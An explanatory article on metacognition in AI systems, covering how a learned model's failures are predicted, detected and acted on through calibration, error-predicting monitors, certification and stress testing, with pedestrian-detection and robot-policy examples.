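# Metacognition in AI systems: how a learned system's failures are predicted, detected and acted on

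## What it means for a system to reason about its own failures

Metacognition in artificial intelligence is reasoning about a learned system, especially about when and how it is likely to fail. The term comes from psychology, where it covers the skills people use to plan their thinking, notice their mistakes and decide whether to trust an answer. In AI it covers various methods, which researchers usually group under introspection, performance prediction, certification and stress testing. All of these methods address the fact that a model trained on examples returns an answer for every input, including inputs on which it is unreliable, and that a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one.

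Confidence scores alone do not fix this, because a network can be highly confident about inputs unlike any it was trained on. A typical image classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, the highest of which is its confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that this confidence is almost always high far from the training data in ReLU networks, a very common family whose units pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network applies one linear formula in each region of the input space, and an input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there the class scores usually grow at different constant rates, so the gap between them widens without limit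 and the top probability approaches one. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score grows with the square of the network's internal features, and proves that this class eventually gets the highest score for almost any input scaled up this way. The proof concerns inputs scaled towards infinity, so it does not cover a photograph taken at night, whose pixel values lie in the same bounded range as those of one taken at noon.

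In a car with automatic braking, a camera might send images to a pedestrian detector, which signals to the braking controller, for each image, whether a person is in the car's path. If the detector misses someone crossing a dark road, the controller receives the same signal it would receive on an empty road.

Production cars have a version of this problem. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) sent an adult-sized mannequin across a road at night while three 2023 models approached at 40 km/h. Across different combinations of clothing and lighting, the Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow when the mannequin wore reflective strips, which make pedestrians easier for human drivers to see. Earlier research by the Insurance Institute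 for Highway Safety found that automatic braking for pedestrians cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads (summarised in Claims Journal's *IIHS*, 2025).

In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed giving major carmakers until September 2031, two years longer than planned, to meet its automatic emergency braking standard. The announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites trouble at high speed and in low light. The proposal would also set procedures for verifying that a braking system can detect a malfunction and alert the driver. This is a form of self-monitoring, but perhaps a narrow one, because a detector that misses a person in the dark may be working as built and have no malfunction in the ordinary sense.

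### Object level and meta-level

In 1965 the psychologist Josef Hart showed experimentally that people's "feelings of knowing" reliably indicate whether they will remember something they cannot currently recall. Proust (2025), in *Metacognition*, recounts that the child psychologist John Flavell later coined the terms metamemory and metacognition, and in 1979 described metacognition as "knowledge and cognition of cognitive phenomena". Flavell and Henry Wellman had treated it as a branch of social cognition, which would limit it to creatures that can attribute mental states to themselves and others.

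AI research has mostly borrowed a more mechanical account from Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), which divides cognition into an object level, which does the work of learning or remembering, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object level. The object level has no model of the meta-level. In monitoring, information flows from the object level to the meta-level and updates the model there, while in control it flows the other way and makes the object level start, continue or stop an activity.

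A system can have either monitoring or control without the other. Control yields no information about the object level, so a system that has only control cannot detect whether its interventions work. Nelson and Narens also describe a "spylike" mechanism, which has information but no control. A car that logged doubtful detections for a later audit but did not change how it drove would be an example.

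Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about their own memory as readings from an imperfect instrument whose distortions could be studied. In one experiment they describe, people studied each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, and then recalled 49%. A machine's confidence score is likewise a measurement, and someone has to check it against outcomes before anyone relies on it.

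Flavell also distinguished automatic from deliberate metacognition, and Shakarian (2026) applies this distinction to AI in *Toward Artificial Metacognition*. Automatic metacognition produces quick signals called cues, such as an unexplained feeling that an answer is right. Deliberate metacognition is slower and includes working out what is wrong, asking for help or deciding how much more effort to spend. Cues take little effort to produce and serve to trigger the more demanding deliberate process. In the car, a cue might be a low confidence score or a disagreement between two detectors, and the deliberate part might be a second pass over the last few images with a larger model. Cues mislead people in known ways. Proust's example is fluency, the ease with which an answer comes to mind, which often accompanies correct recall but creates an illusion of correctness in hurried reasoning.

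None of this requires a conscious machine, though psychologists and philosophers dispute how much consciousness and self-representation metacognition requires in humans and animals. Proust describes one camp that uses the word only for explicit judgements about one's own uncertainty, and another that also includes feelings of uncertainty, which monkeys and infants of 12 to 18 months appear to act on. The second camp still ties metacognition to conscious feeling, partly because keeping one's balance would otherwise count as metacognition. Engineers use the two levels and the two directions of flow without taking up this dispute.

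### A base model and a function about it

*Metacognitive AI* (Wei, Shakarian and colleagues, 2024) represents a conventional AI system as a function y = f(x), where x is the input and y is a description, a prediction or an action. Training determines the function's internal parameters, θ. A metacognitive system adds a second function, g, which can take x, y or the internals of f and returns a judgement about f. The function f is the base model, and g belongs to the meta-level.

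Whether g counts as metacognition depends more on what its output describes than on how it works. A light sensor on the windscreen gives a reading about the road, which is not metacognition. A function that takes this reading and returns "the detector is wrong on three images in ten at this light level" does count, because its output is about the detector. The light reading may still be the best cue the function has.

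In some systems, g is part of the base model, as when a network outputs a confidence alongside its answer. In others, it is a monitor, a separate mechanism that runs at the same time as the model and estimates whether the current output is wrong or unsafe. Engineers can also perform the role of g themselves, for example by establishing before the car is sold that the detector fails on reflective clothing and writing that into its operating limits. In that case the car computes nothing about its own reliability, and the larger system of people and machines around it does the reasoning.

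Wei and colleagues also give a simple form of control, g(x) ? f(x) : h(x), which means that the system uses the main model f if g approves the input and otherwise uses an alternative, h. For the car, h could be a rule that lowers the speed until conditions improve. How well this works depends on g, and Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model trained to flag errors also makes errors. They list the study of how metacognition fails among the field's open challenges.

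### What counts as a failure

Dependability engineering has standard terms for failures and their causes. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. Many errors never cause a failure. If a car's detector misses a pedestrian in one image but finds her in the next, the car may still brake in time, so the detector's failure need not cause the car to fail.

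Work on metacognition uses "failure" for at least three kinds of event, and a method that detects one may not detect the others. The first is a wrong output, such as a missed pedestrian. The second is an unsafe consequence, such as a collision, which depends on speed, distance and the controller as well as on the detector. The third is leaving the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the system is supposed to work. The *Concept Paper*, machine learning guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), formally defines this envelope as the operational domain, the conditions under which a product "is specifically designed to function as intended". EASA also asks for a second, more detailed description of the conditions for the learned component. Developers use it to decide what training data to collect and what to monitor in use.

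A system outside its envelope may go on giving right answers. What it has lost is the evidence that anyone had for trusting them.

Distribution shift, a statistical difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, is easy to confuse with leaving the envelope. Engineers specify the envelope in terms such as speed and illumination, but a shift can occur within those limits without anyone having described it. For example, a pedestrian wearing reflective strips on a lit road could fall well inside a car's stated envelope and still resemble almost nothing in its training set.

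### Measuring a warning

Suppose g issues warnings about the detector's answers. Its precision is the share of warnings that fall on wrong answers, and its recall is the share of wrong answers that get a warning. A false alarm is a warning on a right answer. The detector also has its own precision and recall for finding pedestrians, which are separate from g's. If g returns a graded confidence, someone must choose the threshold below which it counts as a warning. A higher threshold increases recall but also produces more false alarms.

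AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means perfect separation. Psychologists call the underlying ability metacognitive sensitivity and also measure it in other ways, such as with meta-d′.

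Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) defines a predictor p of yes-or-no outcomes as perfectly calibrated if E[y* | p(x) = v] = v for every value v that it outputs, where y* is the true outcome, 1 or 0. For example, it rains on 60% of the days for which a perfectly calibrated forecast gives a 60% chance of rain. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency.

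Calibration makes decisions simple. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and being without one in the rain has a loss of 0.9, so it is best to carry one whenever a calibrated forecast gives at least a 10% chance of rain. But calibration does not make a score informative. An invented set of 1,000 answers from the pedestrian detector illustrates this with two scores. The "flat score" gives every answer the same confidence, while the "lighting score" depends on whether it is day or night.

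| Lighting | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right | Flat score | Lighting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 800 | 760 | 40 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Night | 200 | 140 | 60 | 70% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 (average) |

Both scores are perfectly calibrated over the whole set. The flat score is 0.90 for every answer, and the detector is right 90% of the time. But the score's AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers have the same confidence, so any threshold flags all 1,000 answers or none. The lighting score has an AUROC of about 0.72. A rule that warns whenever this score falls below 0.8 flags the 200 night answers and catches 60 of the 100 errors, a recall of 60%. Its precision is only 30%, since 140 of the 200 warnings are false alarms.

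The table also shows that a shift in driving conditions can make a calibrated score miscalibrated. If the car moves to a route that it drives only at night, the flat score stays at 0.90, but the detector is right 70% of the time. The lighting score remains calibrated as long as the detector is as accurate on the new road at night as it was on the old one. Gopalan and Hu similarly note that a predictor of disease risk can be calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for a small group with a particular medical history.

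Scores can also be poorly calibrated but still useful for ranking answers. Halving every lighting score gives daylight answers 0.475 and night answers 0.35. This raises the expected calibration error from zero to 0.45 but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order.

Some real monitors are well calibrated but poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, while others separate them better but are badly calibrated. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) evaluated probes meant to flag conflicts between facts from different times in language models. The probes had a calibration error below 0.02, but their AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false statements by language models, one method had the second-highest AUROC, 0.638, despite a calibration error of 0.372. Recalibration can correct a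 score like that if enough labelled outcomes are available, but it can do little for a score that does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its estimated reliability is high enough and otherwise abstains. If those estimates separate right answers from wrong ones only weakly, the system must withhold many right answers to avoid errors. If the detector abstains at night, its error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but it withholds 140 of its 900 right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) found that published AUROC values for language models on factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25% had to discard 52% of its valid answers to reduce errors to 5%. The loss was about 28%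 at an AUROC of 0.85 and became negligible only from about 0.95.

Whether a warning is precise enough depends on what it triggers. Shakarian cites a language-model system that reached an overall accuracy of 0.877 even though about half its warnings were false (its error cues had a precision of only 0.488). For the car, a precision of 30% would be hard to accept if every warning caused an emergency stop, and NHTSA is asking for evidence on the risks of unexpected braking. The same precision might be acceptable if the warning only switched on the high beams. In Kidd and Spivey's trials on an unlit road with a mannequin dressed in black, high beams raised the Mazda's average speed reduction from 30% to 68%, and the Honda's from zero to 40%.

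## How the approaches are classified

The grouping of methods into introspection, performance prediction, certification and stress testing comes from *METACOG-23*, Syracuse University's announcement of the First Workshop on Metacognitive Prediction of AI Behavior. The US Army Research Office sponsored the three-day meeting, held in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2023. According to the announcement, AI is becoming more common in military systems although the reasons for its failures are "generally not well understood". The announcement gives the four methods as examples of what researchers had recently explored, but does not define them or explain why these four are listed. The organisers' first objective was to "create a taxonomy", which suggests they did not think they already had one.

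They dropped that objective for the second workshop, a one-day event in Alexandria, Virginia, in May 2025, and planned to "survey" the approaches instead. Syracuse University's *METACOG-25* repeats the four examples with one reference for each, and a call for papers from the journal IEEE Intelligent Systems repeats them in nearly the same words. The workshop's four sessions were divided differently. Two covered particular technologies, namely foundation models (large models trained for general use) and hyperdimensional computing (which represents information as very long vectors).

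The 2023 workshop also led to a 17-chapter book, Shakarian and Wei's *Metacognitive Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One part is titled "Taxonomy of Metacognitive Approaches", but its three chapters cover a cognitive architecture, rules for detecting errors, and trust between people and machines. The chapter on rules, Xi and Shakarian's *Metacognitive AI through Error Detection and Correction Rules* (2025), concerns models that classify movement trajectories. Certification comes much later, in a part on high-stakes uses, and no chapter title mentions stress testing.

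The third meeting was an Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) symposium scheduled for 5–7 November 2026 in Arlington, Virginia. Syracuse University's *METACOG-26* adds to the list critique models (which comment on a language model's output), the learning of metacognitive rules, and metacognitive extensions to cognitive architectures. The organisers expected to accept up to 14 full papers and 12 posters and to publish them as AAAI technical reports. AAAI's *2026 Fall Symposium Series* (2026) lists electronic proceedings as part of the registration fee, but the papers did not appear to be publicly available in early December 2026.

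### One detector, four approaches

Introspection means estimating whether a particular answer is wrong. For example, when the pedestrian detector described earlier reports an empty road at night, a second mechanism might examine the image, the detector's internal activity or its confidence, and estimate a 30% chance that the detector missed a pedestrian. The estimate is useful only if it arrives in time for the car to slow down.

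Performance prediction estimates how well the detector will do on input it has not processed yet. A company planning night deliveries could enter the street lighting and weather along a route, get an expected miss rate, and choose another route if the rate is too high. Prediction also works for single images, so a system could send an image straight to a larger model if the usual detector is likely to fail on it.

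Engineers use certification to establish whether a particular failure can occur for any input in a defined set. For example, they might prove that a detector finds the pedestrian in a particular photograph even when the image is darkened by any amount up to 10%. The proof covers far more images than anyone could test individually, but it does not extend to a different pedestrian. A statistical certificate gives a weaker guarantee over a broader set of inputs. From a random sample of roads, engineers might conclude with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most 2% of pedestrians on similar roads.

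In stress testing, engineers look for the conditions under which the detector fails. A simulator could vary clothing, street lamps and walking speed, moving towards the combinations that give the worst results. One confirmed miss proves that the detector can fail, but if a search finds none, a better search still might. Kidd and Spivey's night-time braking trials, which exposed the problem with reflective strips, resemble a small stress test with hand-picked conditions.

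These results can all be correct even when they seem to conflict. A proof about darkened versions of 500 photographs can hold even if a car hits a mannequin in reflective strips, since the photographs may not show anyone wearing them.

The table compares the usual forms of the four approaches. It also includes rule learning, from the 2026 list, in which a program learns conditions that tend to accompany the base model's errors.

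| Approach | Before or during use | Access to internals | What the result covers | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection | During | Optional | One input | Estimate |
| Performance prediction | Before the model answers, or before deployment | Usually unnecessary | One input or a whole population | Estimate |
| Certification | Usually before | Necessary for most proofs, unnecessary for many statistical bounds | A region of inputs (proof) or a population (bound) | Proof or statistical bound |
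| Stress testing | Before | Optional | Particular failures within the region searched | Examples of failure, sometimes an estimated failure rate |
| Rule learning | Learning before, application during | Usually unnecessary | All inputs that meet a condition | Estimate, sometimes with a bound |

### TRAP

The best-known alternative from the same group is TRAP, which stands for transparency, reasoning, adaptation and perception. Wei and colleagues introduced it after the 2023 workshop, and it became the framework for the opening chapter of the Cambridge book. They tie each aspect to a real failure and to a different position for the metacognitive function g relative to the base model f.

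| Aspect | Position of g | Failure given as an example | A version for the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | g(f(x), θ) | A language model falsely accused a professor of sexual harassment | g explains why the detector reported an empty road |
| Reasoning | f(x; g(θ)) | A robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a woman for 20 feet | The detector's decisions depend on an assessment of its own parameters |
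| Adaptation | f′(x; g(f(x), θ)) | A model trained by trial and error needed retraining after slight changes to its environment | g's assessment leads to a revised detector, f′ |
| Perception | f(g(x), x) | A robot in South Korea mistook a man for a box and crushed him | The detector receives the image together with a rating of how well it sees in such light |

In the transparency formula, g turns the base model's output and parameters into an explanation. In the perception formula, g runs before f, and f uses g's assessment as an extra input. For adaptation, Wei and colleagues also allow the simpler arrangement described earlier, in which g chooses between f and an alternative model.

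The formulas specify where information goes, but not how g obtains its assessment or how far to trust it, so the same position in a formula could hold a proof or a rough guess. The aspects also overlap. Wei and colleagues place learned error rules under adaptation because the rules help correct a model, but they point out that the rules also explain the model's errors, which is a form of transparency. The robotaxi example could equally illustrate a failure of perception if the car did not detect that a person was underneath it.

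TRAP has since become more of a checklist. Keynote slides from Syracuse University (2026) present it as a criterion for artificial metacognition, with a question for each letter. The question for reasoning is whether the system can use a warning to make a correction or alert the user. Such questions can help a designer notice a missing ability, but they do not sort methods into classes.

### Cues, monitoring and control

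Shakarian divides the signals that trigger a correction more finely, into four kinds of cue. One kind comes from a model that detects errors. In one system for solving Sudoku, a neural network fills in the grid, another network picks out the entries that look wrong, and a conventional solver corrects them. Shakarian also includes uncertainty estimates and detectors of inputs unlike the training data in this category.

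Another kind of cue comes from alternative models for the same task. Researchers train several networks on the same data and learn which ones tend to disagree with the main network when it has made an error. Critique models describe in writing what may be wrong, and the base model can use this description in a second attempt. Consistency checks find outputs that break a requirement that people wrote or a program learned from data. If the car's detector reports a pedestrian in one image, nobody in the next and the same pedestrian in a third, a consistency check could flag the gap.

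All these cues concern an output that already exists, so the scheme classifies only ways of monitoring a system during use and leaves out proofs and stress tests completed before deployment. Its categories also partly overlap, since disagreements between alternative models serve as inputs to an error detector. The scheme is still more useful to someone building a runtime monitor than the single word "introspection", because each kind of cue needs different material: labelled errors, spare models, written criticism or a set of constraints.

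For language models, *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) again divides metacognition into monitoring and control. Control here includes planning, choosing a strategy and redirecting effort, as when a model that has low confidence in its answer looks it up. The survey separates research that measures these abilities from research that tries to improve them. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues) makes a similar division between strategies for managing a problem and metacognitive strategies, such as intellectual humility and taking another perspective, for managing those strategies.

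Dividing the field into monitoring and control shows that the workshop's original list leaves out control. Introspection, performance prediction, certification and stress testing are all ways of assessing a model, and none determines what to do with the result. But the division is too coarse for choosing a method of assessment, because monitoring includes both mathematical proofs and feelings of doubt. Shakarian also finds uneven progress across the two, with the largest advances in cues for identifying errors and "very little work" on the control of cognitive resources.

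### Architectures with a model of themselves

Researchers were building metacognitive programs well before they worried about errors in deep neural networks. In 2005, AAAI published papers from a symposium on metacognition in computation, on topics including real-time planning and "perpetual self-aware" agents. Much of this older work is on cognitive architectures, which are programs that imitate the general organisation of a mind, with components for memory, perception and choosing actions.

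In this tradition, a metacognitive system needs a model of itself. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) defines such a system as one that "exploits self-models in its interaction with itself". The self-model may be a diagram of the program's components or statistics about its behaviour, but not a model of a robot's body.

One systematic review covers 36 architectures that keep records of their own processing in an episodic memory, a store of particular past events. In one of its examples, a household robot plans to hang the washing outside because the forecast is sunny. When the forecast changes to rain, the robot can trace which decisions depended on the earlier forecast and revise only those. A confidence score for the robot's latest thought would not qualify on its own, because it is not recorded as part of a sequence of events.

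Meta-AQUA, a story-understanding program from the 1990s, used such a record to learn from mistakes. When a story contradicted its expectations, it examined the trace of its reasoning, explained what had gone wrong and chose something to learn. MIDCA, a later architecture, has separate modules for cognition and metacognition. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) calls this design hierarchical because the metacognitive modules sit above ordinary cognition, observing and modifying it.

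Laird and colleagues propose to do without the extra modules. Their starting point is the Common Model of Cognition, an outline of the components that designers of several architectures consider necessary for a human-like mind. In their version the same machinery handles a task and reasoning about the task, and the only difference is whether the contents of working memory concern the world or the agent's own processing. This requires three additions:

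- Each component reports its current state to working memory, such as a failed retrieval or low confidence in a result.
- An episodic memory allows the agent to reconstruct how it reasoned earlier.
- The agent can represent imagined situations, with a label that prevents it from confusing them with the present.

One example is an agent playing the word game Wordle. It retrieves the word "tripe", and its memory for facts returns a signal that the word is uncommon. Its episodic memory retrieves no particular occasion on which the agent met the word, but returns a signal that the word is very familiar. Neither signal would be enough alone, but together they lead the agent to conclude that the word is probably a previous answer and discard it.

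Parts of this design already exist. In the architectures Soar and Sigma, an agent that cannot choose its next action automatically creates a "substate" that records why and gives it a place to work on the problem. ACT-R, another long-established architecture, has no equivalent mechanism. Lebiere, Thomson and colleagues (2025) propose in *An Architectural Approach to Metacognition* that metacognition in ACT-R works by extracting approximate numerical information about the components and placing it in working memory, where general cognitive processes can respond to it. This is close to the proposal by Laird and colleagues; Christian Lebiere and Andrea Stocco worked on both.

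It is hard to tell how well this approach works. Laird and colleagues give worked examples but don't measure whether their additions improve performance. Nolte and colleagues found no shared standards or benchmarks across the 36 architectures, and they criticise designers for borrowing directly from human psychology and "repeatedly reinventing the wheel" instead of building on earlier systems. The approach is also hard to apply to a learned detector. A trace can show that the detector reported an empty road and that the car accelerated as a result, but the mistake arose among the detector's numerical parameters, so detecting it requires some other cue.

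### Whether the list holds together

The workshop's list is flawed as a classification because its four names refer to different properties of a method. "Introspection" refers to the source of the method's information, "performance prediction" to its output, "certification" to the strength of its conclusion, and "stress testing" to a procedure. A single method can therefore belong to several classes. Shakarian's earliest example of an error-detecting model is a 2016 paper by Daftry and colleagues whose title, *Introspective Perception: Learning to Predict Failures in Vision Systems*, covers two of them.

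Certification and stress testing also overlap. A program that tries to prove that the detector never misses a pedestrian in a set of images may instead find an image in which it does, which is the kind of result a stress test is meant to find. Some methods fit none of the categories. The 2023 programme included talks on using the failure of a robot's plan as a trigger for reasoning about objects and on the role of metacognition in mutual trust between people and machines.

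The list still provides convenient headings, because most researchers who certify networks do not also build runtime monitors, and the two groups use different mathematics. But the columns of the first table are a better basis for comparing methods, because every method has an entry in each column and those entries determine what someone can do with the result. For example, a car company that needs a warning within a tenth of a second has to rule out any method that runs only before deployment, whichever heading it falls under.

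### The dispute over the word

Several researchers who favour the term "metacognition" criticise how others use it. Liu and colleagues find no clear definition for language models and note that papers often apply the word to a model that merely reviews and revises its output, which corresponds only loosely to the psychological concept. One definition they collect requires a model to judge its competence from its internal representations, and another requires it to maintain its performance by changing strategy when the task changes, so a model could easily meet one definition and fail the other. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) call the term "conceptually and analytically unstable" in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, having found it in work on prompting, document retrieval, calibration and tool use.

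Psychologists had the same trouble earlier. Nolte and colleagues quote Ann Brown, who in 1987 described research on metacognition as a "many-headed monster of obscure parentage". In the dispute over self-representation, Proust (2019) objects to the assumption that metacognition must be a thought about a thought, arguing that this settles a theoretical question by definition and holds back new research.

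The replies differ in how much they exclude. Liu and colleagues accept every usage and record the differences, which suits a survey but leaves the word too broad to distinguish much. Nolte and colleagues require a self-model that the system itself uses. Ji and colleagues define metacognition by its function, as using information about a system's own states, outputs and history to manage what it does later. They answer the complaint that this treats machines as people by saying that the definition does not refer to consciousness and that the regulation may be spread across models, tools, users and organisations. They count monitoring as metacognitive only if its result is available for evaluation or control.

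These definitions can classify the same case differently. Suppose a stress test shows that the car's detector fails at night, and the manufacturer responds by limiting the car to daytime driving. This could count as metacognition under Ji and colleagues' definition, because the manufacturer uses information about the detector to regulate it. It would not count under Nolte and colleagues' definition unless the car itself contained the finding and acted on it. The broader definition seems more practical for studying failures, since engineers do much of the reasoning about a deployed model, but it makes the analogy with a single mind much looser.

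Another objection is that this work already exists under other names. In 2022 AAAI held a symposium on how machines can assess their own abilities. Its call for papers used the term "competency self-assessment" and invited work on uncertainty, formal methods and meta-reasoning, topics that largely overlap with metacognition. Roboticists use the terms "proficiency self-assessment" and "robotic introspection", which *Robot Proficiency Self Assessment Using Assumption Alignment Tracking* treats as similar but separate research areas. Work on performance prediction also appears under the name "predictable AI".

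The names have multiplied partly because researchers in each discipline start from a different question. Computer scientists have usually asked first how often a system is wrong, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a traditional focus on aggregate figures such as average error or the time between bugs. Control theorists ask whether a machine will stay within safe limits when disturbed, and mechanical engineers ask under what loads and conditions it will break. Specialists in human factors start with the operator, who has to know when to rely on the machine and when to step in. The workshop announcements also mention business schools, and researchers there would naturally ask what an error costs and who pays for it, but the closest item to that question on the first two programmes is a 2025 talk about financial decision-making.

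Chuprov and colleagues consider an objection to their case for metacognitive AI, that similar work already exists under other names. They agree that this work is promising, but reply that researchers are solving isolated problems with custom methods and lack a common theory. The organisers of the 2026 symposium similarly argue that metacognition goes beyond detecting unfamiliar inputs and measuring uncertainty because it also covers corrective action, security and the use of computing power within one framework. Both replies depend on what happens after a warning, since Shakarian's own scheme already counts uncertainty estimates and detectors of unfamiliar inputs as metacognitive cues. Chuprov and colleagues find the least research on what happens after a warning, so for now the case for the new name rests largely on work that researchers have yet to do.

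## Introspection by a second model trained on the first one's errors

Engineers can build a monitor for introspection by collecting the base model's mistakes and training a second model to predict them.

### The recipe

The method has five steps:

1. Run the base model on held-out data, meaning labelled examples that played no part in its training.
2. Compare each output with the correct answer and label it right or wrong.
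3. Train the monitor to predict that label from the input, from the base model's activations (the values its internal units produce), or from both.
4. Choose an alarm threshold using further data that neither model has trained on, for example the score that only 5% of right outputs exceed. Conformal methods, which a later section explains, choose it with a statistical guarantee.
5. Run the monitor alongside the base model and send its alarms to a part of the system that can respond.

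For the pedestrian detector, engineers might collect 50,000 labelled images from drives that were not used to train it. If the detector is wrong on 2% of them, the monitor has 1,000 errors to learn from.

The engineers probably have many more images in the detector's training set, but the detector's errors on those images make poor labels. A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, which leaves few errors, and many of those may be oddities such as images with the wrong label. The activations are misleading too, because a network often responds differently to an image it has nearly memorised than to a new one. A monitor trained on this data would learn to recognise kinds of error that seldom occur on the road.

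Shakarian nevertheless describes monitors of this type as trained on the same data as the base model. That can work if the base model still makes plenty of errors on its training data, or if errors are created artificially. The error-finding network in the Sudoku system described earlier learned from wrong entries generated for that purpose. Another solution is to split the data into five parts, train five copies of the base model on a different four parts each, and collect each copy's errors on the part it wasn't trained on.

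Serious failures may be too rare to learn from directly even in held-out data. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) deals with this problem in robot navigation, where catastrophic failures seldom happen. It splits the prediction in two:

p(f | z) = ∫ p(f | φ) p(φ | z) dφ

Here z is the camera image, f is a navigation failure, and φ is the set of features that a monitor of the vision system extracts from the image. The monitor learns from errors in depth perception, which provide far more examples than crashes do. A separate estimate gives the chance that these errors lead to a navigation failure.

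A monitor that reads only the input can raise an alarm before the base model has finished, and its design can be used with any base model. A monitor that reads activations can use information about how the base model processed the input, but engineers need access to those activations and may have to retrain the monitor whenever they retrain the base model.

### Origins in robot vision

In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) built an early monitor of this kind for a small drone that flew through forest using a single forward-facing camera. The drone's vision software estimated depth by comparing successive images, and a planner then scored 78 possible five-metre paths.

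The researchers labelled the images automatically. During data collection the drone also carried a pair of stereo cameras, whose depth measurements served as the correct answer. Each image's label was the share of paths that the single-camera system had correctly judged to be clear or blocked. The researchers collected about 60,000 images in summer and winter, and kept 10,000 for validation. They divided the data into unbroken sequences because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, and a random split would have made the test too easy.

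The monitor processed the current image with one network and the motion between recent images with another. A simpler model turned their combined features into a failure score between 0 and 1. When the score passed 0.5, the drone abandoned its plan and moved without rotating for three seconds to get images from different positions.

Daftry and colleagues tested the monitor on recorded images by discarding those with the highest failure scores and measuring the depth error on the rest. This reduced the error more than discarding the images on which the vision software was most uncertain. The monitor also worked with two other depth estimators, including an inaccurate one whose confidence predicted its errors hardly better than chance.

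In flights on a light tether required by regulations, the drone covered more than 1,000 metres on average without crashing, significantly further than without the monitor. The monitor raised alarms during overexposure, sudden rotation and flight over open ground, which was absent from the training data. But the researchers had no correct depth measurements during these flights, so they could not count false alarms or missed failures. The extra distance is evidence for the monitor and the evasive movements combined, not for the monitor alone.

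### Detectors for learned robot policies

Recent work applies the same idea to robot policies, the learned models that choose a robot's movements. Many of these are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm.

*SAFE* (2025) ran three such models on many tasks, recorded activations from the last layer and labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. It then trained a small network on this data to produce a failure score at every step, without needing to mark when an attempt went wrong. The network adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

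The real-robot test covered 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. The monitor's AUROC was 0.87 on tasks it had trained on, but only 0.64 on three tasks held out of training. In simulation, the same version averaged 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones. The paper suggests that the real tasks were more diverse and their failures had less in common.

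In one simulated test, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step, when only the opening scene and the instruction were available. These early alarms probably reflected a difficult task or starting position, since the robot had hardly had time to make a mistake.

Other alarms come after the failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) therefore separates detection, an alarm at any time before the attempt ends, from early detection, an alarm no later than the failure. The time available for early detection varies with the type of failure. In the paper's real-robot data, attempts in which the robot got stuck failed after 3.8 seconds on average, while errors in placing or inserting an object came after 8.3 seconds.

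*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called MIND that also explains its alarms. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The researchers match features to descriptions such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next", and keep a description only if it still fits on new attempts. MIND computes a failure score from a weighted sum of the named features' recent activity, so each feature's contribution to an alarm is easy to calculate. If "gripper closing next" is active but "gripper near the bowl" is not, the policy is probably about to close the gripper too early.

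In simulation, MIND's named features detected one robot model's failures with an AUROC of 0.991. A monitor that read the full activations scored 0.988 but raised twice as many false alarms, so the explanations did not make detection less accurate. But MIND may not give much warning before a failure, because its training examples of failure start only when an attempt goes wrong, such as when the robot drops an object.

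### Detecting failure or just counting time

Robot tests can make a useless monitor look excellent, because an attempt often ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing attempt continues until a time limit. An alarm that simply goes off after most successful attempts have finished will therefore catch nearly every failure.

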